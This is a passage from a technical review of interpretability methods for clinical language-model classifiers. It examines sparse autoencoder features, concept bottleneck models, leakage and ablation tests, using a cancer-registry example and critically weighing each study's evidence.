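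Wu and colleagues claim that the features reveal the hidden meanings of more than 90 per cent of medically irrelevant tokens, but no person judged those meanings. Their automated test used stop words (common words such as "and") that the model had highlighted for some code. A word counted as explained if that code was among the ten listed for one of the word's most active features. By this measure, the autoencoder explained 91 per cent of the words and an encoder with random weights explained 37 per cent, so the test is fairly lenient. The lists of codes also came from the same model and apparently the same notes. The result is good evidence that the features at a stop word affect the code for which the model highlighted it, but it doesn't show whether a person could name those features.

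The features were also barely more precise than the highlights. Wu and colleagues divided the drop in the top code's probability by the total change in all the other codes, so a higher score means a more targeted effect. Removing the autoencoder's features from the highlighted tokens scored 0.326, compared with 0.316 for removing the whole tokens.

In the human test, a licensed physician and a medical trainee played odd one out. Each item showed the four tokens that most activated a feature, with some surrounding text, plus one random token to pick out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The experts succeeded on 49 per cent of items for the main autoencoder and 56 per cent for a variant, against 41 to 45 per cent for simpler methods. Random weights scored 44 per cent. With about 100 items for most methods, many of these gaps could be due to chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues had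 a similar result with random directions in BERT. Finding the odd token shows only that the other four have something in common. Nobody asked the experts to name the feature or use it to check a code.

### Suppressing the template

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use features both to explain a classifier and to change it. The classifier reads an intensive care patient's discharge note and predicts whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. It might learn that a certain template or a missing section goes with a higher death rate, and then fail at a hospital with different forms. Mu and Chen's method, CAST, targets features that represent such artefacts.

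CAST starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on 200,000 MIMIC notes. Mu and Chen tried two medical language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, which accepts longer texts. The autoencoder has 8,192 features, up to 64 of which can be active on any token.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then names the features. For each one, it reads the ten passages where the feature is most active, writes a description, assigns a category and marks whether the feature relates to mortality. It also proposes search terms for the ICD-10 database and may choose a code only from the results. This prevents invented codes, but Gemini can still choose a wrong one. The prompt instructs Gemini to propose medical search terms even for features that detect formatting, so having a code doesn't show that a feature is medical.

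Gemini repeats the whole procedure three times. CAST suppresses a feature only if all three runs call it a formatting or de-identification artefact and unrelated to mortality. About half of the features that at least one run called artefacts meet this condition. Agreement between runs was good, but three runs of one model can agree on the same mistake. If S is the set of suppressed features and w_j is the direction of feature j, the classifier's activity at each token becomes

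h̃ = h − Σ_{j in S} f_j w_j

Mu and Chen freeze the layers up to this point and train the later ones on h̃. Subtracting the artefacts, instead of replacing *h* with the autoencoder's reconstruction, keeps any medical information and any artefacts that the autoencoder missed.

The suppressed features respond to line breaks, semicolons, the placeholders that replace names and dates, and tick boxes such as "(x) yes". Suppressing tick-box features would be risky in cancer text because some pathology reports use tick boxes to record whether tumour reaches the edge of the specimen, so a feature that looks like formatting might encode that finding. Mu and Chen acknowledge that artefact features may contain valid clinical information and recommend expert review before clinical use.

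The last component is an audit trail for each prediction. It ranks features by their estimated effect on the score for death:

a_j = Σ_t f_{t,j} (g_t · w_j)

Here f_{t,j} is the activity of feature j at token t, and g_t describes how the score responds to small changes in the activity at that token. A positive a_j means the feature pushed the prediction towards death. This improves on the heart failure display that Metzger and colleagues proposed, which would list active features whether or not the model used them. Mu and Chen compared the estimates with the effect of removing features in 30 notes. The rankings agreed closely (average correlation 0.976), but the errors averaged 38 per cent of a typical effect. They excluded notes with a predicted risk below 5 or above 95 per cent, so the check doesn't cover the model's most confident errors.

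### Mortality results and doubtful names

The MIMIC-IV data contain 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of which are for patients who died within the 30-day window. In the table, AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who died than to one who survived; guessing gives 0.5. Each cell lists the result for ordinary fine-tuning first, then the result for CAST with its standard autoencoder.

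| Model and layer | F1, threshold 0.5 | F1, tuned threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.260 / 0.296 | 0.294 / 0.300 | 0.832 / 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.255 / 0.284 | 0.261 / 0.270 | 0.825 / 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.176 / 0.279 | 0.329 / 0.341 | 0.867 / 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.203 / 0.304 | 0.279 / 0.309 | 0.856 / 0.852 |

The large gains in the first column mostly disappear when each model has its own tuned threshold. Mu and Chen made eight such comparisons, including those with a second type of autoencoder, and CAST's advantage was not statistically significant in any of them. CAST did bring the predicted probabilities closer to the true death rates in seven of the eight. Deleting artefacts from the notes before training was sometimes as good as CAST. For Clinical-Longformer at layer 8, it gave the same F1 (0.304)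 but a lower AUC.

An experiment on ClinicalBERT gives better support for the labels. Blocking artefact features improved the model's performance, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made it worse. Gemini therefore sorted the features into useful groups. But CAST is mainly meant to work across hospitals, and Mu and Chen did not test it at another one. Their second dataset, MIMIC-III, comes from the same institution as the first and supplied 120,000 of the notes used to train the autoencoders.

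No clinician checked the names or used the audit trail, and Mu and Chen say both steps are still needed. By contrast, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, credits five clinicians who work with the company Doctolib for reviewing feature interpretations. A reviewer would have had much to discuss about some of CAST's influential features.

| Feature | Gemini's description | Example of activating text | ICD-10 codes assigned |
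|---|---|---|---|
| 6730 | Worsening or new symptoms | "worsening pain" | Flare-ups of COPD and of myasthenia gravis |
| 4415 | Soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds | "abd : soft" | Abnormal bowel sounds |
| 1645 | Presence or absence of major surgery | "major surgical or invasive procedure :" | Complications of surgery |
| 7197 | The lung, particularly lung cancer and masses | "lung sounds very diminished" | Non-cancerous lung disease |

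The main results label feature 6730 "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but the printed example looks like advice on when to call a doctor after an operation. A clinician who saw this short label would look for a lung problem that the patient may not have. Feature 1645 seems to respond to a section heading, which would make it an artefact feature that escaped suppression. Feature 4415, which represents a normal abdomen, raises the predicted risk of death more than any feature in the main list of influential concepts, but it isn't on that list. An auditor would want to see it because a normal abdomen is a strange reason to predict death.

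Feature 7197 is the closest of the four to a tumour-type feature. Its description mentions lung cancer, but its example is about breath sounds and none of the codes is for a tumour. It may respond to the word "lung", which also appears on the specimen line of the invented report. One example per feature isn't enough to establish what these features represent, but the audit trail can mislead the reader about a feature's meaning even when it reports the feature's effect accurately.

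### One direction per diagnostic chapter

The names can come from hospital coders instead of a language model. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, sorted 8,617 MIMIC-IV discharge notes by main diagnosis into 17 ICD-9 chapters, such as circulatory disease and neoplasms (tumours). They ran the notes through 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families and extracted features with existing sparse autoencoders.

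For each chapter, they ranked features by how well each one alone separated the chapter's notes from all the others. They chose features on half of the notes and tested them on the other half. At the best layer, the top feature reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. In ten of the 11 models, a probe with access to all the neurons reached 0.90 to 0.93, so a single feature often captures most of what a probe can find. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built a direction for each chapter, which they call a concept center:

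v = W_d (average f inside the chapter − average f outside it)

They then took the ten best features per chapter and counted how many were active on five kinds of text. The figures are for the Qwen models.

| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10 |
| A diagnosis alone, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| The chapter title alone | 1.3 to 2.9 |
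| Notes from the neighbouring chapter | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport and food | 0 to 0.016 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical narrative and not just to disease names. That may be right, but length could explain part of the drop, because a full note gives a feature far more tokens on which to activate than a two-word diagnosis does. They also assume that the way they chose the features guarantees the score of ten, but a feature can separate chapters well without being active on every note. The low count for the neighbouring chapter is more convincing, since those texts are also full notes.

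To test whether the directions affect the output, each model was asked to pick a note's chapter from a lettered list, and the correct chapter's direction was added to its activity at the last token. In the four Qwen models that could do the task properly, this raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.04 to 0.07, from starting points between 0.38 and 0.58. Random directions of the same size did not raise it as much, and subtracting the chapter direction lowered it. Adding the direction that most directly promotes the correct letter did not reproduce the effect, so the letters themselves did not explain it. The gain was below 0.02 in all six Gemma models. In two of them the confidence interval included zero, and in a third, MedGemma-4B, random directions raised the probability slightly more than the chapter direction did.

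These experiments show that the directions can influence an answer. But the researchers chose each direction using the correct answer from the coder's label, which a registrar checking a classifier wouldn't have. Their experiment with free-text diagnoses has the same limitation. There, steering towards the correct chapter produced one or two more correct answers per hundred notes. They argue that the hospital department could supply this information in practice, but an oncology department would only indicate that the patient probably has cancer.

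II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98 per cent of notes, yet its internal activity separated the chapters clearly. Adding the correct direction raised the probability of the right letter from 0.06 to 0.14. If a cancer-text classifier failed like this, a strong colon feature beside the label "lung" could alert a registrar to the mistake, though it would not faithfully explain the label.

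The neoplasms chapter contributed 892 notes, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues give no separate accuracy or steering result for it. The closest result they give is that a newly trained autoencoder's directions resembled the original ones in all 17 chapters. Even a good result for neoplasms would provide little evidence about tumour types, because lung cancer and colon cancer belong to the same chapter. For the same reason, the chapter's direction could not help with the invented report.

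The paper's list of chapters also wrongly gives sense organs the codes 390 to 459, which ICD-9 uses for circulatory disease, and every later chapter has its neighbour's codes. The range for neoplasms is correct. The counts in the list add up to 9,217 notes instead of 8,617. These may be misprints, but a mix-up would not show in the AUC figures, because a feature separates a group of notes equally well whatever the group is called.

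In a final experiment, an orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared pairs of answers by Qwen3.5-27B to questions about bones and joints, without seeing the features. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had predicted that the raters would prefer the answer with the higher activity along the musculoskeletal direction. Excluding ties, they did so in 56 per cent of 194 judgments, and in 76 per cent of the 50 with the largest difference in activity. Both raters judged the same pairs, so there were fewer independent comparisons than these numbers suggest. If the result holds, the direction could help to choose between two answers, but the experiment did not test whether a clinician would benefit from seeing the direction's name.

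### Tumour names and the model's own categories

A registry that wanted tumour-type features could train an autoencoder on its own kind of text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, using about 195,000 medical questions, mostly from exams. Their autoencoders explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance in the activity of two Gemma-2 models than general-purpose ones did. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the comparison used the type of text their autoencoders were trained on. Their examples include features for infectious mononucleosis and femur injuries, while the general autoencoder had features for "often" and "get".

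Even so, one of the medical features responds to "lapse" in mentions of both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, so medical training evidently doesn't prevent features for parts of words, such as "-oma". The abstract mentions human evaluations, but the paper describes only automated scoring. Exam questions are also much tidier than hospital notes or pathology reports.

A better autoencoder might also make it clearer that the model's categories differ from the registry's. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* examined a model trained on sequences of clinical events from MIMIC-IV and concluded that it had learned a system of clinical categories distinct from the ICD. The two systems overlap, since feature activity matched ICD-based diagnoses set aside for testing, and some single features looked like known syndromes. A language model interpreted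 the features, and event records are not prose, so the finding is only a warning for cancer text. The warning is reasonable because the ICD also serves billing and record-keeping, and predicting events does not particularly require reproducing its divisions.

When Wu and colleagues raised single features to a very high value, 928 of them could switch on a code, and those 928 switched on 3,449 codes in total. They infer that the features represent broader concepts than the codes do, although a random encoder produced a similar pattern. A feature can also be narrower than a clinical finding. *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* measured how many features a model of chest X-rays and their reports uses for one finding. The effective number was 76.9 with a standard method and 22.3 with a method designed to reduce it. If "lung cancer" were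 spread over dozens of features in a cancer-text classifier, a registrar who saw one of them would have a small part of the evidence, and could infer little if that feature were absent.

Some of a classifier's categories might span several of the registry's. For example, a classifier could have a feature for tumour found outside the organ where it began. That would be the most helpful feature to display for the invented report, but a search for one feature per primary site would miss it because it would be active on metastases from every site.

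If researchers rank thousands of features by how well they pick out lung cancer reports, one of them must come first, and they can name it "lung cancer" whether or not the model has such a category. The name can mislead even when the feature has a respectable AUC. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports describe lung cancer, and that the top feature is active on 80 of those and on 90 of the other 900. Its AUC is 0.85, well within the range that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for their best features. Yet more than half of the reports labelled "lung cancer", 90 of 170, are about some other cancer. Seeing the counts of 80 and 90 would help a registrar more than seeing the name alone.

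## Models built to predict through named concepts

Most of the features in the previous two sections got their names after training, and many of the names were doubtful. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, the designers choose the concepts before training. They then train the model to score those concepts and compute the label from the scores alone.

### Scores first, then the label

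For a text *x*, the model computes

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The network *g* turns the text into a list of concept scores *c*, usually between 0 and 1, and *f* turns the scores into the label *y*. Often *f* is only a weighted sum for each class. A very small model for the invented pathology report might use

lung = (lung tissue) + 2 × (TTF-1 positive)

colon = (CK20 positive) + (CDX2 positive)

Suppose *g* misreads "negative for TTF-1" and scores "TTF-1 positive" at 0.9, but correctly scores the other three concepts at 1. Lung gets 2.8 and colon gets 2, so the model returns "lung". A registrar who sees "TTF-1 positive" among the reasons can check the stain results and set the score to 0. Lung's score then falls to 1, and the label changes to "colon".

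The design is appealing because the explanation seems faithful by construction, since *f* takes only the concepts as input, and because an expert can correct a concept and see the label change. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds that an expert can supply a finding in advance, as when a radiologist tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

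But *g* needs training labels for the concepts, and registries store codes for site and histology, not for every stain. Correcting a concept also takes time. In the invented report, the diagnosis line comes soon after the stain results, so a registrar who looks up TTF-1 could read the diagnosis almost as quickly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to check.

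Tests of correcting a model's concepts often involve no people. In the image study *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), "human intervention" means adding the correct class's top-ranked concept to an image's description. This raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong, but choosing the concept requires knowing the correct class. The steering experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues had the same weakness.

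### ShifaMind

*SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) adapts the design to hospital coding. The model assigns 50 common ICD-10 codes to discharge notes from 113,918 admissions in MIMIC-IV, using 160 concepts, most of them single words such as "fever", "troponin" and "metastasis". None of the 50 codes is for a cancer, and the concepts "neoplasm" and "malignancy" don't identify an organ, so a cancer registry would need its own list of concepts.

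A medical language model first turns the note into a list of 768 numbers per token. The list at an opening marker, p_t, serves as a summary of the whole note. Each concept has a query, an adjustable list of numbers that starts out tied to the concept's name. Through attention, each query collects information from the tokens that match it best. The model averages the 160 results into a single list, p_c, and computes

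g = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁[p_t ; p_c] + b₁) + b₂)

z = LayerNorm(g ⊙ p_c)

code scores = W_d z + b_d

Here *g* is a gate, not the concept network above. It is a list of 768 numbers that σ keeps between 0 and 1. ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the gate can let an entry of p_c through or shrink it. LayerNorm rescales the result.

The concept scores that a clinician would see come from a separate output, ĉ = σ(W_c p_t + b_c). Sved and Lu trained it on labels from NegEx, a rule-based program that detects negation. A concept counts as present if its word appears at least once outside phrases such as "denies" or "no evidence of". This rule would presumably mark "diabetes" as present in a note that mentions only the mother's diabetes.

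The training loss has three parts:

L = 2.0 L_diag + 0.5 L_align + 0.3 L_concept

L_diag penalises wrong codes, L_concept penalises wrong concept scores, and L_align rewards similarity between p_t and p_c. None of these losses requires the query for "metastasis" to keep representing metastasis. Sved and Lu acknowledge this and do not treat the queries as validated detectors of the named concepts.

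The table compares ShifaMind with some alternatives. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the 50 codes. LAAT and KEPT are earlier coding models without concepts.

| Model | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ShifaMind | 0.712 | 0.942 |
| LAAT | 0.711 | 0.947 |
| ShifaMind without concept queries | 0.689 | 0.936 |
| KEPT | 0.687 | 0.941 |
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.164 | 0.699 |

ShifaMind and LAAT are statistically tied on F1, and LAAT ranks the codes slightly better. The plain bottleneck, the only model here that predicts the label from the displayed concept scores alone, did far worse.

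### A way around the concepts

ShifaMind does not use the concept scores it displays (ĉ) to predict diagnosis codes. If a coder sees "metastasis" with a score of 0.9 and sets it to 0, the predicted codes stay the same. The displayed scores are a second prediction from the same note, and the model can no longer respond to corrections.

Sved and Lu nevertheless claim that no information bypasses the concepts, because p_t affects the codes only by scaling p_c, and the output would be constant if p_c were zero. Both points are true, but the scaling itself can carry information from p_t to the codes. For example, take a version with two numbers per list and two codes, lung and colon, where p_c is (1, 1) for every note and so contains no information. The gate can still produce (0.9, 0.1) when the text summary p_t indicates lung and (0.1, 0.9) when it indicates colon. LayerNorm turns these into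 (1, −1) and (−1, 1), from which the last layer can pick the right code using only information from the text summary.

The concept queries do not restrict the model much either. They can collect any information stored in the tokens by the language model, and L_align pulls the result towards the summary. When Sved and Lu replaced p_c with p_t, which removes the queries altogether, the model kept 97 per cent of its F1 and still scored slightly above KEPT. The architecture can therefore reach nearly all of its accuracy without the queries, but how far the full model relies on them is unknown. Combining the summary of one note with the p_c of another would help to show which of the two determines the code.

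Sved and Lu's interpretability scores don't settle the question. One is the share of true diagnoses that a model predicts while also correctly detecting at least one related concept. ShifaMind scored 0.704 and the plain bottleneck 0.147. But ShifaMind found 76.1 per cent of the true diagnoses, averaged over codes, and the plain bottleneck 16.2 per cent. Of the diagnoses each model found, about 93 per cent had a supporting concept for ShifaMind and 91 per cent for the plain bottleneck, so nearly all of the gap in scores reflects accuracy. Another score is the share of true diagnoses that a model finds when the note contains a related concept. ShifaMind scored 0.836 and the plain bottleneck 0.361, but this also measures accuracy. The last score measures how strongly the codes respond to changes in the input to the diagnosis step, which for ShifaMind is p_c, regardless of what p_c represents.

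For each of 917 correct predictions, they also hid the words in the note for the five concepts most correlated with the diagnosis. For the high blood pressure code, one of these words was "hypertension". The probability of the diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for the other diagnoses in the same note. This shows that the model uses relevant words, as any good text classifier would. No clinicians took part in the study.

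### Concepts scored by similarity

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, keep the direct link from concepts to label and automate the concept labels. They ask ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, which gave 216 concepts for a set of news articles with four classes. A sentence embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, then scores every concept on every training text:

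S_j(x) = E(c_j) · E(x)

Here E(c_j) is the list for concept *j* and E(x) is the list for the text. The method took about 1.6 hours on a dataset of 560,000 texts, whereas a language model needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000. Similarity may not be precise enough for pathology, since "positive for TTF-1" and "negative for TTF-1" are about the same subject and could get similar scores.

Sun and colleagues then apply automatic concept correction, which keeps a score if it is positive and the concept belongs to the text's true class, and otherwise sets it to zero. They train a layer of concept neurons to reproduce the corrected scores and a final layer to predict the label from those neurons.

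The correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average. On Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 93.1 to 98.1 per cent, slightly above the 97.8 per cent of an ordinary fine-tuned model. A bottleneck can therefore classify text accurately, and the 0.164 in the ShifaMind comparison may be due more to that version or task than to the design.

However, the correction uses the label to decide which concepts are present. Suppose a training report describes a lung nodule that has spread from a breast tumour. The scores below are made up.

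| Concept and its class | Similarity | After correction, if coded as breast | After correction, if miscoded as lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass in the lung (lung) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Smoking history (lung) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Previous lump in the breast (breast) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Oestrogen receptors (breast) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The report does describe a mass in the lung, but when it is correctly coded as breast cancer, training pushes that concept towards zero. Over many reports, the neuron named "mass in the lung" will come to represent something like "a lung cancer report that mentions a mass". If the registry has miscoded the report as lung cancer, training keeps the lung concepts and removes the breast ones, which makes the coding error look well supported.

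The correction step needs the true label, so it cannot run when the classifier is in use. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a similar breast report "lung". Its concept neurons have learned to be active for one class at a time, so the screen will probably show "mass in the lung" and "smoking history" and omit the breast lump, even though the report mentions it. The label does follow from these scores, but the corrected concepts tend to hide conflicting evidence when the label is wrong. The original similarity scores would have shown evidence for both cancers, which could have prompted a registrar to read the report.

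A case study by Sun and colleagues gives some evidence that their concepts affect the output. Switching off the concept "overpriced" changed 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79 per cent of these as containing complaints about the price. In training, the correction would have set "overpriced" to zero for every positive review, including those that called the restaurant expensive.

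Sun and colleagues also report a human test of "faithfulness", in which crowdworkers compared concept names with the texts that most activated each neuron. They rated the new model 4.12 out of 5 on average, against 2.75 for a comparison system that had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. They preferred the new model's explanations in half of the comparisons. These judgments measure only whether an explanation is plausible, because the workers could not see how the model had reached its output.

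### Leakage

Even a plain bottleneck model with carefully labelled concepts may not explain its predictions. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that training requires each concept score to predict its concept but doesn't stop the score from containing other information, which is called leakage.

For example, tumours of the colon and stomach can both be positive for CK20. Suppose *g* gives "CK20 positive" a score of 0.95 in positive colon reports and 0.75 in positive stomach reports. Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept is perfectly accurate. But *f* can separate the two cancers with a cut-off at 0.85. A registrar would see "CK20 positive" both times and could not tell why the labels differ. If she confirmed the stain on a stomach report by setting the score to 1, a correct label would change to "colon".

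Almudévar and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images. In one test, the model had to name an object's shape from concepts that did not include shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 100 per cent of the time, while variants that give *f* only yes-or-no concept values were right about 30 per cent of the time. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best possible with the true concepts, which makes the leakage here about 70 percentage points.

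Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty to the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to

(z_j − 3)² if the concept is present, and (z_j + 3)² if it is absent

where z_j is the model's internal score for the concept. All CK20-positive reports are pushed towards the same value of 3, and random noise added to the scores hides small differences that remain. A weight, γ, sets how strict the penalty is.

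The table lists results for an ordinary bottleneck, then for the strictest minimal one. The leakage column shows the share of uncertainty about relevant facts outside the concept list that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal.

| Images | Leakage (%) | Label accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (computer-drawn objects) | 18.1 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 30.1 |
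| CIFAR-10 (everyday photos) | 18.5 / 17.6 | 73.8 / 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 / 2.4 | 77.6 / 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 / 0.7 | 91.1 / 88.7 |

The remedy removed all of the leakage on the two artificial datasets, but it also made the model nearly useless there because the concepts contained little information about the label. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and left almost all of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower accuracy should not count against the method, since it shows that the model relies less on information outside the listed concepts. A registry would still have to deal with the extra coding errors that lower accuracy causes.

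The leakage measure can also miss important leakage. With the mildest penalty, measured leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5 per cent, yet the model still named every shape correctly. Information about the shape must have been getting through, but the measure covers only other facts, such as the colour of the floor.

A simpler remedy is to convert each concept to yes or no and train *g* without using the label. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), this rules out leakage by definition. In the CK20 example, both cancers would then get a 1. A registry could also test an existing model for leakage with a method from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). The method trains one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's concept scores, starting with the concepts least related to the label.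 If the classifier trained on the scores predicts the label better, the scores are leaking information about it.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, arguing that concept lists are almost never complete. A model restricted to its listed concepts cannot use anything else, however clearly the input shows it. He trained a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and another 500 unnamed units. Its training also penalised the label error that remains when every concept is set to its true value. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for a restricted model. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the restricted model's, and correcting them improved its labels.

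The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For a typical species, they shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the restricted model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from a much less accurate model that is also limited to the listed concepts.

The 26-point gain is a good argument for using such a model to assign labels, but a weaker one for showing its concepts to someone who checks them. The unnamed units probably account for much of the gain, and a registrar cannot inspect them. If they cause a wrong label, the named concepts may all be correct, and the registrar will find nothing to fix.

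Corrections can also do harm when an expert makes only some of them. The small model at the start of this section shows that this can happen even without leakage. For example, a lung adenocarcinoma might be negative for TTF-1, CK20 and CDX2, but *g* wrongly scores TTF-1 0.9 and the other two 1. Lung gets 2.8 and colon gets 2, so the errors cancel out and the label is right. If the registrar corrects only TTF-1, lung falls to 1 and the label becomes "colon". She has to correct the other stains as well to restore the right label.

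Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied how often this happens. They prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm however close a model comes to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. This is because *f* may have learned to combine a mistaken concept score with the unnamed units, and a correction changes only the score.

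They then trained bird classifiers on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the average error at some point rose above the error with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse. This reduced the figure to 51.4 per cent and made the worst increases much smaller, with almost no loss of accuracy. The increases were already small, and the percentages include even tiny ones. Still, a registrar would correct only two or three concepts, so she would usually stop partway through such an order.

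These corrections came from stored labels and were treated as correct, but a registrar's corrections would sometimes be wrong. The title of *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) raises a separate question. In the bird experiments, the harm was also greater when the concept list left out more of what determines the label. A registry with 69 primary sites and a short list of stains and findings could easily have this problem.

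## Tests of whether a named feature drives the prediction

The designers of a concept bottleneck model decide how its concepts determine the label, although leakage can undermine that design. Features that researchers find after training have no designed link to the label. A feature called "lung terms" may have led the classifier to predict "lung", or it may be active only because the report mentions the lung. Researchers can use several tests to distinguish these cases without involving a clinician, but each test can mislead.

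### Removing a feature

In an invented example, a classifier has two categories, lung and breast, and three features. One, "hospital template", is an artefact feature that responds to a particular hospital's form. A report activates the features as follows.

| Feature | Activity | Weight for lung | Weight for breast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung terms | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Breast terms | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
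| Hospital template | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The classifier multiplies each activity by its weight and adds up the results:

lung = 2.0 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 1.2 = 2.9

breast = −2.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

P(lung) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.9 − 0.6)) = 0.91

To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its activity to zero and repeats the calculation.

| Removed | Lung score | Breast score | P(lung) | Label |
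|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.91 | lung |
| Lung terms | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.71 | lung |
| Hospital template | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.69 | lung |
| Both | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | breast |

The template matters slightly more than the lung terms, so a screen that shows only "lung terms" gives a plausible and true but incomplete reason. A registrar would find the lung terms in the report and feel reassured. Now suppose the same hospital sends a breast cancer report with no lung terms, breast terms at 1.0 and the template again at 1.5. The scores are 1.6 for lung and 1.3 for breast, and the classifier returns "lung" because of the template.

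Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a label by removing the feature and checking whether the label changes. But in the first report, each feature can make up for the loss of the other, so removing either one alone leaves the label unchanged. A researcher who removed one feature at a time and counted changed labels would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Measuring the change in probability and removing features together both help, but there are too many combinations to try them all. The autoencoder in CAST, the method for suppressing artefacts in discharge notes, has 8,192 features, which form more than 33 million pairs.

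Removing a feature can also change the output by giving the later layers values unlike those in training, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of removing random features. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) made this comparison for a small model trained on coded hospital events, such as test results and prescriptions. The drug warfarin raises INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and the model had partly learned this. The researchers removed or weakened the features for a high INR, which should have weakened the model's association between warfarin and INR.

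In three of four experiments, the chosen features had a larger effect than the average random set of the same size. But in one of those three, the intervention strengthened the association, and none of the four effects fell clearly outside the range for random sets. The largest effect would have looked convincing without that comparison. Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive but not significant.

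Subtracting only the unwanted feature's contribution, as CAST does, reduced the noise about 86-fold compared with replacing *h* with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

### Keeping only the features on the screen

The reverse test keeps the features that a clinician would see and sets all the others to zero. If the label stays the same, the displayed features are sufficient for it. In the invented example, "lung terms" passes because it gives a probability of 0.80 for lung by itself, but the template by itself gives 0.82. Both are sufficient and neither is necessary, so a pass shows only that the displayed features could have produced the label on their own. A failure is more informative, because if the ten features on a screen don't reproduce the classifier's label, the screen has left out something important.

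Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, applied both tests to ordinary text classifiers. They also propose a new type of autoencoder, ClassifSAE. Most autoencoders learn from every token of a large and varied collection of text. ClassifSAE learns only from the texts the classifier was built for, and only from the activity at a single token, the one from which the model predicts the label. Its loss has three parts:

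loss = λ₁ L_reconstruction + λ₂ L_label + λ₃ L_frequency

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction of *h*. The second requires a small classifier to predict the model's label from a chosen subset of the features, which pushes information about the label into that subset. The target is the model's label even when it is wrong, because the aim is to explain the model. The third part penalises any feature that is active on more than 10 per cent of the texts in a training batch. After training, Le Bail and colleagues keep only the chosen subset, as 20 concepts.

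The tests compared ClassifSAE with four alternatives. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that splits a signal into independent parts. ConceptSHAP searches for concepts from which the rest of the model can recover its prediction, and HI-Concept also trains its concepts to have a large effect on that prediction. The fourth is an ordinary autoencoder that keeps the ten strongest features for each text. The tests covered seven language models and four tasks: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets.

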